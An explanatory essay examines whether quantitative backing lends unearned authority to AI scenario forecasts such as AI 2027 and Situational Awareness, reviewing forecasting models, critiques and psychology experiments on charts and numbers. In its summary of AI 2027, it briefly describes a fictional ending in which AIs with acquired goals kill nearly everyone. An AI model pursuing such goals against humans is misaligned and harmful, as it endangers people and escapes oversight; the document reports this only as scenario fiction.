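# Whether quantitative backing lends unearned authority to AI scenario narratives

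## What counts as unearned authority in a forecast?

A scenario narrative describes, step by step, one way the future could go. Military planners and oil companies have written such stories for decades, and in the 2020s people who expect very capable AI within a few years took up the form. Some of the most widely read AI scenarios come with quantitative backing, meaning figures, charts, equations, simulations and appendices meant to support the story. Critics say this backing makes speculation look like research. Defenders say that writing down numbers lets readers see and correct a forecaster's assumptions. Economists have long had a similar quarrel over the models used to put a price on climate change.

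A claim has unearned authority when the numbers that come with it lead readers to believe it more than those numbers justify. Numbers often do justify some belief. A chart showing six years of measured growth is some reason to expect a seventh, but it is no reason to expect the treaty between the United States and China that appears later in the same story.

### Two widely read scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month account of how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In the story, the systems of a fictional company, OpenBrain, learn to do all of its coding in 2027, then all of its research, and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one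 ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months, changes how it builds its systems and keeps them on the human side. The site's tagline is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast", and the authors write that they tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". The site's *Research* page lists five supplements, on computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after coding is automatic, the goals AIs might acquire, and security against theft. The authors also published simulation code. They call their undertaking an impossible task and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has kept revising the forecasts, most recently in August 2026.

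*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people do, could plausibly arrive by 2027. It runs to 165 pages and about 50,000 words, by the count of Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and went on to found an investment firm. His central chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, that better algorithms add about as much again, and that tools and other fixes bring further gains by turning chatbots into agents. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to a preschooler and GPT-4 of 2023 to a smart high-schooler, and argues that another scale-up of the same size should bring another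 jump of the same size. Accepting this, he writes, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". The later chapters read more like a story, in which automated researchers make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and the American government has its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He bases the AGI date on trend charts and multiplication, without a simulation. He describes his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

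### What a forecasting model contains

A forecasting model is a set of explicit rules that turns assumptions about the present into a statement about the future. The AI 2027 supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), *Timelines Forecast*, is a good specimen because its parts are simple. It estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding work of the company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. (The full definition is stricter: on 5% of its computing budget the company could run 30 such agents for every research engineer it employs, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.)

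The simpler of the supplement's two methods starts from the time horizon, which is the length, in human working time, of the tasks an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluator METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures it by timing skilled people on over a hundred software tasks, running the AI on the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time people needed. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works alone. METR warns that it doesn't apply to all two-hour office work either, because the test tasks are cleaner than most jobs. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

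Lifland and Jurkovic's projection of the time horizon requires parameters, which are numbers the modeller must set before the model can run. One is the time the horizon takes to double, which they set at 4.5 months. They based this figure on data, but the data were consistent with more than one choice. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 gave a doubling time of about 7 months, the trend from 2024 onward gave about 3.5, and they chose a figure in between.

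They also need a functional form, the shape of the equation that links time and the horizon. Under an exponential, every doubling takes the same 4.5 months, whereas under their superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. An AI needs ten doublings to get from a horizon of 15 minutes, where the model starts, to one of 256 hours. That takes 45 months under the exponential and 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / 0.1, or about 29 months, under the superexponential. Both figures leave out any further speed-up from AI doing the research. Lifland gave each of these two shapes a 45% chance and growth that slows down a 10% chance.

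Since nobody knows the right parameters, the forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times with parameters drawn at random from chosen ranges. One run might use a doubling time of three months and the next a doubling time of eight months, and each run produces its own arrival date. For Lifland's version of the time-horizon method, the middle 80% of dates ran from 2025 to 2039. This spread is the forecaster's own uncertainty passed through the equations, though readers can easily mistake it for a margin of error like a pollster's or a physicist's. If he had chosen narrower ranges, the spread would have been narrower, even with no new facts about AI.

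A forecast's median is the date by which an event is 50% likely to have happened, and its mode is the single most likely date. The two differ when the spread of dates has a long tail on one side, as it does for AGI, which cannot arrive in the past but could arrive many decades from now. The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' mode. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group wrote that clarification in January 2026 after several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had by then moved to the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than his original median but about three and a half years later than the mode.

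### How the appendix joins the story

The date in AI 2027 did not come from the simulation linked from the story, though a reader who finds such a link will probably suppose that it did. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. The team forecast computing power early and carried the figures straight into the text. The timelines supplement came later, when moving the story's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and it served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. The forecast of progress after coding automation fell somewhere between the two, since it helped the team space out the later milestones.

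An argument can still be good if someone writes it down after reaching the conclusion, so this order of work does not by itself discredit the supplement, but it does change what the supplement is evidence of. If the date had come out of measured trends, a reader could learn something about the trends from it. Because the modelers built the model alongside a date they already found plausible, it shows only that the date is compatible with the trends under assumptions they consider reasonable, which is a weaker result.

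The supplements also support some parts of the story much better than others. The account of computing power draws on chip production figures. For the AIs' ultimate goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and put the most likely one into the story, and Lifland recalled to Filan that they gave that goal perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. No supplement models the committee vote that decides between the two endings. Lifland acknowledged that the team tried to get the high-level points right and filled in details it knew to be individually unlikely. But the story is written in one voice, so the invented parts read the same as the well-supported ones.

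The story itself also draws readers in. Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, and that they are more likely to read it to the end. AI 2027 is written as a scenario partly for that reason. It persuaded people, but that does not show that its numbers were the cause.

### The charge and the reply

The fullest statement of this criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal. Titotal argues that AI 2027 differs from other short stories about AI because it is presented as a forecast backed by rigorous modelling, and that this may be why it went viral. A casual reader sees the data and graphs and assumes that the forecast either extrapolates solid evidence or rests on a strong understanding of what drives AI progress. After working through the code, titotal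 believes neither is true. Titotal considers toy models and science fiction harmless, but objects to "treating shoddy toy models as rigorous research, stapling them to hypothetical short stories", and to people then basing life decisions on the result.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a reply to that critique, starts from the same decisions, which people have to make anyway. Anyone who plans for AI is already acting on some guess about when it will come. Someone who publishes probabilities and the reasons for them gives others a guess they can inspect. Most talk about the future of AI would fail titotal's kind of scrutiny far sooner, because it offers nothing to examine beyond a question or two. The economist Tyler Cowen had taken the critique as proof that such forecasts need formal modelling and traditional peer review; the reply answers that titotal's critique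 was itself peer review. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in their own defence that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

These positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because the criticism is about readers who only look at the graphs and the reply depends on readers who open the code. Both could be correct, in which case the dispute would be about how many readers of each kind there are and whether the careful readers' findings reach the others.

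### Three claims inside the charge

The charge becomes easier to test once one splits it into three claims:

1. Numbers raise readers' belief in a scenario.
2. The rise exceeds what the numbers are evidence for.
3. The excess survives publication of the assumptions.

Suppose a reader who has seen only the story gives superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a 10% chance, then raises that to 30% after seeing the charts and appendices. Suppose also that she would settle on 15% if she knew exactly how the modellers had arrived at every number. The quantitative backing then justifies 5 points of the 20-point increase, and the other 15 are unearned authority. If the modellers publish their parameters, their code and a plain account of what they guessed, her estimate may fall to 15%, which would mean publication has removed all the unearned authority. If it falls only to 25%, 10 of the 15 unearned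 points remain.

An experiment can test whether numbers raise belief by giving one group of readers the story alone, giving another group the story with its quantitative backing, and comparing how much each group believes it. The numbers could have no effect or even lower belief, since some readers distrust statistics. In that case, the backing would not be lending the story unearned authority, however good or bad the model was.

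It is harder to show that this authority is excessive, because that requires a standard for what the numbers are worth, which no survey can supply. Someone has to examine the model to find out which results come from data and which from the modeller's judgement. According to titotal, a model should have a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it. The defenders reply that this is the standard of physics and is too high for a question on which people must act with poor evidence. Given the same graph and the same reader response, someone who accepts the stricter standard will find much more unearned authority than someone who accepts the looser one.

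The defence rests mainly on openness, so it depends most on whether the excess authority remains after the assumptions are published. AI 2027 is a demanding test of this. Lifland and Jurkovic published tables of parameters with a reason for each, and linked their code. But they added the plain warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" only in December 2025, eight months after the launch. A patient reader could have worked that out from the tables in April, but readers may be unable to make any use of a published assumption unless they are also told how weak it is.

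None of the three claims requires that the authors meant to mislead anyone. A forecaster can believe every parameter he sets and warn readers on the first page, yet still leave them more certain than his model justifies, because the extra certainty comes from what they infer from the presence of a model. Titotal, among the harshest critics of the modelling, writes that the authors seem genuinely open to criticism and found them helpful in correspondence. How much a reader should believe the forecast is not settled by their good faith, though it is relevant to judging them as people.

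## Do equations, charts and precise figures make readers more trusting?

Psychologists and data visualisation researchers have run many experiments on whether numbers make claims more believable, with conflicting results. Most used short material, such as a research paper's summary, an advertisement or a paragraph about a drug. In one experiment, readers rated research more highly when its summary contained a meaningless equation. A second team retested trivial charts, the best-known example, and found no such effect. Replacing words with numbers does change people's estimates and choices, but part of that change is justified because a number is often more informative than the phrase it replaces.

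### A meaningless equation

After moving from pure mathematics into social science, Eriksson suspected that people there held mathematics in too much awe. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), recruiting 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and most had read at least ten research reports. Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on the job prospects of former prisoners, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

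Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from a paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

On average, readers marked an abstract 4.7 points higher when it had the equation. Their answers varied a great deal (the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 21 points), so the effect is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also depended on what people had studied:

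| Field of degree | Readers | Average rise in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Only the last two rises are statistically significant, and 16 medical graduates are too few to say much about. The effect was no weaker among people who had read over 100 research reports than among those who had read 10 to 100, so practice in reading research gave no protection.

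Because the equation was nonsensical, any marks the research gained from it reflected unearned authority. But the added sentence also told readers that the researchers had developed a model, which even someone who skipped the symbols could have taken as a sign of extra work. Eriksson didn't test a version with the sentence but without the equation, so the equation's own effect is unclear. His readers also rated the quality of the research rather than how likely its findings were to be true. No published replication is easy to find, so the result rests on one sample and one pair of abstracts.

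### Trivial charts

*Blinded with Science* (2014), by Aner Tal and Brian Wansink of Cornell University, reports the best-known experiments on charts. In one of them, described in GBH's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014), 61 people read that an invented drug strengthened the immune system and made colds 40% less likely. Half of them also saw a graph that repeated the numbers in the text. Cornell's press release, Newswise's *Blinded by non science*, reported that 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed in the drug, compared with 67.7% of those who didn't. The gap is large, but with about 30 people in each group, it amounts to only nine people.

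Tal and Wansink then looked for the reason. The graph did not help people understand or recall the figures, according to Lab Online's *Sometimes a graph is just a graph*, and confidence in the drug was highest among those who saw the graph and agreed with the statement "I believe in science". In a further experiment, people who saw a drug's chemical formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, while those who read a description of the formula in words expected 3.8, FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014) reported. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts and formulas persuade because readers associate them with science.

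Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, considered a more charitable explanation, that the chart had helped people judge how well the drug worked. They repeated the chart experiment four times on two crowdsourcing platforms, with a total of 623 people. The text with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though they thought the gain was probably very small.

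Statisticians disagree about how to analyse ratings on a seven-point scale like the one in these replications, so Kay and Dragicevic, in *A Multiverse Reanalysis of Likert-Type Responses*, analysed the same answers with nine methods. Under all nine, three of the experiments showed no difference in persuasion, and in the fourth the text alone persuaded people more. By the simplest method, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 7,700 tries.

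These replications rule out a large effect more firmly than a small one. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people per group. The replications had between 60 and 90 people per group, enough to detect effects of about half a standard deviation. Tal and Wansink's gap was larger than that, but an effect as small as Eriksson's would take about 400 people per group. Still, the only clear difference the replications found was in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and marks this one as failed.

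By March 2018 journals had retracted several of Wansink's other papers, for faults such as duplicated material and unreliable data, and had corrected more, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018). A BuzzFeed investigation had described researchers in his group collecting data first and then analysing it in many ways until some hypothesis held up. The chart paper was not among the retractions. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analysed that study himself to test a specific hypothesis, and that another researcher had since reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis can show that the calculations were right, but showing that the effect is real takes new participants. The replications used new participants and did not find the effect, which is a better reason to doubt it than Wansink's record is.

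Pictures of brains have a similar history. An often-cited study by McCabe and Castel found that brain images made reports of research more convincing. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, psychologists in New Zealand led by Robert Michael then repeated the experiment with 197 people and found no sign of the effect.

Other evidence suggests that charts matter under some conditions. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues cite earlier work in which news articles with static charts seemed more credible than articles without them, while interactive charts made readers more engaged but had no significant effect on credibility. In their own experiments, they changed a chart's appearance but not its data. Colour made the chart's message more credible, and hand-drawn lettering and cartoonish bars made it less credible. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (2024) cites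 research in which charts tended to make people more confident in their decisions, which could happen even if the charts did not change those decisions.

A chart's stated source may affect readers' trust more than the chart itself does. Li, Brossard and colleagues showed 517 people graphs about the nuclear fuel cycle, varying the format, interactivity and stated source. People judged the data largely by the stated source and by how much trust they already had. How well they understood the graph had no relation to how credible they found it.

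### Figures in place of words

The evidence that numbers change belief is stronger when they replace a vague phrase. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement. Most saw one from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Depending on the version, it said that 97.5%, 97%, "97 out of 100", "more than 9 out of 10" or "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. A control group saw an advertisement for a mobile phone. Everyone then estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had reached that conclusion and rated their certainty from 0 to 100.

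People who read the phrase "an overwhelming majority" estimated the agreement at 62% on average, about the same as the control group's 63%. Those who read "97.5%" estimated 78%. Across all the versions with numbers, estimates were about 13 points higher than with the phrase, and certainty was about 20 points higher. Half of the messages also began with "based on the evidence", which made no difference.

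The added belief was mostly earned, so this result supports the critics of quantified scenarios less than it seems to. Surveys and literature reviews put the true figure at around 97%, so the numbers moved people towards the truth. They also gave people more information than the phrase did, since a reader can reasonably take "an overwhelming majority" to mean anything from two thirds upwards. A forecast of when AI will do all of a company's coding has no such known value behind it. The same rise in certainty could therefore be justified in the first case and unjustified in the second.

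In this experiment, the more precise statements also produced higher estimates. Myers and her colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the more precise statements mostly contained larger numbers too. For example, "97.5%" is both more exact than "more than 9 out of 10" and a stronger claim.

In a second experiment with 809 people, half wrote down their own estimate before reading the message. Those who had guessed first gave final estimates 7 points higher than those who had not, and were about 9 points more certain, though one might expect a prior guess to make people resist the official figure.

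Putting a fact in numbers can also change how much weight people give it. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection, involving more than 23,000 participants. Participants chose between options that each had one advantage, such as a cheaper hotel and a better one. The researchers randomly chose which quality to give as a number and which to give in words or pictures. When the hotels' ratings were in numbers and their prices in symbols, 51.6% of people picked the better, more expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were in numbers and the ratings in symbols.

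In another of these experiments, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance, and the other was more likely to stay with the company. The researchers told participants exactly what each phrase meant, for instance that "almost certain" was 95%, so every version gave the same facts. When both chances were in words, 32.7% chose the engineer more likely to advance. When both were in numbers, 27.9% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was in numbers, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was.

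The team calls this quantification fixation, and it persisted when money was at stake. In one version, 1,000 people picked a real worker and received a bonus based on how well that worker had done in a trivia game. They could see workers' scores in a mathematics game and in a game about angles, and the mathematics score was the better predictor of trivia performance. People who saw the angles score as a number and the mathematics score as a bar earned 6% less than people who saw the reverse. The effect appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments; the remaining one tested a possible explanation. One team ran them all, but few findings about numbers have as much supporting evidence.

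These experiments measured choices between options, so they do not show that people trust a number more than a phrase. They do suggest a separate risk for scenarios that quantify only some things. AI 2027, like most scenarios, gives figures for things such as computing power and the length of tasks that AIs can do, but only words for others, such as politics. If quantification fixation extends to forecasts, readers will give too much weight to the parts with figures, even when every figure is sound.

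### Decimals

Scenario models usually produce more exact figures than anyone could justify, so it matters whether precision itself persuades. In research from 2014, Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer asked volunteers to judge how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions. Volunteers judged the people with more exact answers to be more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* gives the example of a distance of 20.85 miles rather than 21 miles. In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game and chose which audience members should advise them in later rounds. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*.

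Zhang and Schwarz (2013) summarise their earlier finding that people rely more on precise statements only when they consider the speaker cooperative, knowledgeable and trustworthy. When people doubted any of these qualities, precision no longer influenced their judgements.

Decimals can even make a figure slightly less believable. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) had 3,422 American adults fill in a mock website that calculated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The answer was always about 2%, but the number of decimal places varied at random, so one person might see 2% and another 2.13% or 1.867%. People found the whole number the most believable, and 7% to 10% more of them rated it highly believable than gave that rating to the decimals. The number of decimals accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation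 in belief. When participants compared two versions directly, large majorities thought them equally believable.

Another result from the same experiment is more relevant to long technical supplements. Some participants answered 11 questions before seeing their risk, and others answered 17. The researchers thought the longer questionnaire might make the estimate seem more credible. It did not, though six extra questions are only a small increase in visible effort.

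Differences on a rating scale may not lead to differences in behaviour. Krull, Boecker and Loschelder (2021), in *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, put up signs in university buildings saying that stair climbing cut the risk of a heart attack by either 60% or 61.87%. In two preregistered field studies, one of which recorded 23,766 lift journeys, neither sign changed how people moved. This is weak evidence about precision, however, because about 90% of people in the second study were already taking the stairs, which left little room for any sign to increase stair use.

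### When equations put readers off

All of these experimenters showed participants the numbers. Outside the laboratory, readers can stop reading, and a page of mathematics gives many of them a reason to stop. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations in all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals of ecology and evolution, and how often later papers cited them. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from non-theoretical papers. If equations simply made research look more authoritative, we would expect papers with more equations to be cited more often.

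The estimated effect of appendix equations on citations was very close to zero but imprecise, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer citations to 52% more. Fawcett and Higginson suggested that authors could move mathematics to an appendix to reach a wider audience, but warned that a main text without the equations may gloss over assumptions that strongly affect the results. An author who moved the equations but ignored the warning would have a readable text backed by a technical appendix, with the most important assumptions in the part that fewer people read.

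A group led by the physicist Jonathan Kollmer disputed the finding. The group found no such pattern in the citations of 1,000 papers from *Physical Review Letters*, as Physics World reported, and argued that the effect in biology came from the way Fawcett and Higginson had plotted their data. Fawcett and Higginson rejected this in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016). Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas replied in *Reply to comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* (2016) that citation counts are too noisy to settle the matter either way.

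Even if biologists do cite papers with many equations less often, distrust may not be the reason. The equations weren't assigned at random, so these papers may be about narrower subjects, and biologists may find them hard to use rather than doubt them. The citation counts are still a reason for caution about Eriksson's result, since the people he paid to read an equation might have stopped reading if they had come across it on their own.

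### Why numbers might persuade

Eriksson's preferred explanation is that people who cannot check a piece of mathematics assume it is good. This fits his finding of no effect among readers with scientific degrees. It also fits an earlier study he cites, by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. Eriksson acknowledges that he did not test this explanation and that the groups may have differed in something other than mathematical training. He also mentions the broader possibility that people are impressed by what they don't understand in any field.

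Deference may explain why the equation swayed readers and the charts did not. Readers can easily check a bar chart that repeats two numbers from the text, so they have no reason to defer to it, but a chemical formula or an equation full of undefined symbols is hard to check. Dragicevic and Jansen retested only the chart, so their work neither confirms nor refutes Tal and Wansink's result for the formula. If deference is the explanation, a simple graph of past progress in AI should create less unearned authority than a simulation that most readers cannot follow.

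Precision may also signal how much a speaker knows. In ordinary conversation, people try to be as exact as their knowledge allows, so someone who reports 3,012 visitors rather than 3,000 has probably counted them instead of guessing. Listeners are usually right to rely on the exact figure. Zhang and Schwarz use this reasoning to explain why precision loses its influence once people doubt the speaker. The inference fails when software supplies the digits. A Monte Carlo simulation will give a median to the nearest month, or even hour, from inputs that a forecaster chose by intuition. Participants in the kidney cancer study knew their figure came from a calculator, which may be why the decimals did not impress them.

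Another explanation is that numbers help people understand. The climate experiment supports this best, since people gave more accurate estimates when they had a figure. The small gains in comprehension that Dragicevic and Jansen found also support it. The result for the nuclear graphs is evidence against it, because understanding and belief were unrelated there. Where this explanation holds, the defenders of explicit models have a good case, because readers believe more as a result of knowing more. But their belief is still only as sound as the figure, and a clearly presented guess may leave them with an accurate understanding of a claim that is wrong.

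Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because numbers are easier to compare, which requires no trust in the source. It is easy to see that 95% exceeds 80%, and by how much, but comparing "almost certain" with "a very good chance" takes more thought. To test this, they replaced scores such as 25/100 and 75/100 with the equivalent but awkward 23/92 and 51/68, and the effect weakened. They also tested two rival explanations. The effect persisted when they gave a range instead of an exact figure, which counts against precision as the cause, and people did not consider a quality more important when it was expressed as a number.

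Their results and Eriksson's suggest that different readers are vulnerable. Eriksson's meaningless equation impressed people without scientific training, while quantification fixation was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers. Actual skill with numbers made no difference to the fixation. Both results can be true, because an unreadable equation is different from a readable score. A software engineer reading an AI scenario may recognize that a formula is meaningless and still give too much weight to the trends that happen to have figures.

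### From an abstract to a scenario

Participants in these experiments read a few sentences, or looked at a chart or two, and answered questions soon afterwards. The two AI scenarios are far longer, and much of the quantitative backing for AI 2027 is on separate pages. A reader who spends two hours with a story also reacts to its characters, its plot and the author's reputation. These could outweigh any effect of the numbers, or that effect could build up over many charts. The experiments also provide little evidence about how long any effect lasts. Myers and her colleagues say they do not know how long theirs lasted or whether it would survive a counter-argument, and AI scenarios meet counter-arguments within days.

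Readers of the drug claim had no earlier opinion about the invented drug, but many readers of AI scenarios already have views about AI. If they respond like the people who judged the nuclear graphs, those views and the authors' names will shape their reaction more than the charts do. A reader may find Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts more credible because both worked at OpenAI, whether or not the forecasts include a quantitative model.

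An experiment could separate these influences by randomly assigning readers to different versions of a real scenario. One group would read the story alone, another would read it with its charts, and a third would read it with a link to a technical supplement but no time to open it. A fourth would read it under the same conditions as the third, but with a link to a supplement whose parameters the experimenter had made up. If the third and fourth groups believed the story equally, and more than the first did, the mere existence of a supplement would be making the story more believable. Half of each group could see the authors' real names and half could see none.

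The experiment would need a modest number of readers. Each would state the probability of a superhuman coder by a given year. If their answers spread about as widely as those in the climate experiment, with a standard deviation of 25 points, a rise of 5 points would be a fifth of a standard deviation. By the rule of thumb above, detecting it would take about 400 readers per version, or 1,600 for all four. Comparing named with unnamed authors within each version would take more.

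The experimenter should also ask readers about an event that no supplement models, such as the committee vote in AI 2027. Charts of computing power give some evidence about when capable AI will arrive, but none about how a committee will vote. If readers who saw the charts also became surer of the vote, they would be trusting the story more than the charts justify, since the charts support, at most, its forecast of computing power.

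## Who reads the technical appendices, and what do other readers assume?

Probably only a small share of the people who came across AI 2027 read its supplements. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks of its launch, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A video by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, *We're not ready for superintelligence*, roughly summarizes the scenario and reached far more people. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, 80,000 Hours reported. That averages about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the video's length, so at most 29% of views could have reached the end.

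The AI Futures Project does not seem to have published visitor counts for the supplements, but Similarweb (2025), which estimates web traffic, put the average visit to the whole site in October 2025 at 2 minutes 45 seconds and 2.29 pages. About 49% of visits ended after one page, so the others must have averaged about 3.5 pages. Those could include a supplement, but also the About page or the footnotes. An adult reading at a normal pace of 240 words a minute gets through about 660 words in 2 minutes 45 seconds. Schwarz gives the length of the timelines supplement alone as 24 pages in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which he offered partly as a much shorter piece for people who had not read the original. An average can hide a few very long visits, and October was six months after the launch, when the most interested readers had probably already visited.

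Some people did read the supplements closely, and Kokotajlo and colleagues replied to several of them. Steve Newman, a critic who publishes commentary on AI, noticed an estimate in the supplement on progress after coding automation. Reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years if AI did nothing to speed up the research, according to that estimate. The story fits this work into about a year, and Newman objected that a single stage of research that AI could not speed up would spoil the schedule. Someone who read only the story could easily miss how much it depends on this speedup. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained had read the timelines supplement and told Lifland that it ignored two of the host's four main concerns and assumed away a third.

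Other long reports also go unread. Doemeland and Trevino (2014), in *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?*, found that nobody had ever downloaded about 31% of the bank's policy reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes separate summaries for people who will not read its full reports. The physical-science volume of its *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) has a 39-page summary for policymakers and a 150-page technical summary. According to TIB's *4 AR6 Quantification*, the full set of reports from that round has 10,047 pages and about 8 million words. At 240 words a minute, it would take about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, to read.

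The IPCC also has a procedure that protects people who read only the summary. The Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains that governments must approve every sentence of the summary for policymakers, but accept the underlying report as a whole. Scientists decide whether the governments' proposed changes are correct. A minister who reads only the 39-page summary can therefore rely on other people having argued over each sentence. *AI 2027* received feedback from more than 100 people but describes no line-by-line check of the story against its supplements. Such a check would be difficult, because much of the story is invention that no supplement covers.

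### What readers see without opening a supplement

Visitors to the AI 2027 site who never open a supplement still see many numbers. A panel of forecasts runs alongside the scenario, as Lifland mentioned to Filan on the podcast AXRP. The site's research page introduces all five supplements as "detailed research supporting these predictions". A reader can learn from that line that the research exists without learning what it contains.

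In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that many people seemed to have missed the supplements, although they turned the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". The supplements cannot have made people who never noticed them trust the story more, but they might have had that effect on people who noticed the links and did not follow them. The critics worry about the second group. Traffic figures cannot distinguish the two groups, because neither opened the supplements.

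A little knowledge of the model could mislead readers of one chart. AI Futures Project posted the chart on social media, and it showed the time horizon of AIs rising steeply to 2027. The simulation had not produced this simplified curve, which was drawn to match the story. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group says that the scenario went viral but the timelines model did not. It argues that most people who saw the chart would not have known about the model and would have taken the curve as intended, as the progress that happens in the story. But the group concedes that the few who did know about the model may have assumed that it had generated the curve, and they would then have credited the chart with more than it contained.

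The video's audience had other reasons to trust it. 80,000 Hours attributed the video's success to more than a dozen factors, including the story form, the presenter, the production and "credibility signals", meaning citations of serious researchers. Viewers who believed the video because of the people it cited might have believed it just as much if no simulation had existed.

### The year in the title

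The scenario's front page calls it the authors' "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, so a reader could reasonably assume that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. But 2027 was only the single year they thought most likely, and their median estimates were later.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be several years before the median year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of that year is only 23%, and it does not pass 50% until 2030.

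Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the gap by listing things that could slow AI down. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance, a story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. AI progress in the most likely course of events is therefore faster than it will probably turn out to be.

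Within weeks, a critic in *Comments on AI 2027* called the title very odd, since the forecasters' own medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and pointed out that the warning would be "falsified immediately before it is needed". Lifland replied that all of the scenario's authors had a mode of roughly 2027 and gave the milestone at least a 20% chance of arriving by then, with Kokotajlo close to 50%. The team had kept 2027 in the title after Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028, partly because the two years seemed about equally justified. Lifland also sympathised with the worry that the team would lose credibility if 2027 passed without superhuman coders. His own median was 2030, so he thought the title's date would probably turn out too early.

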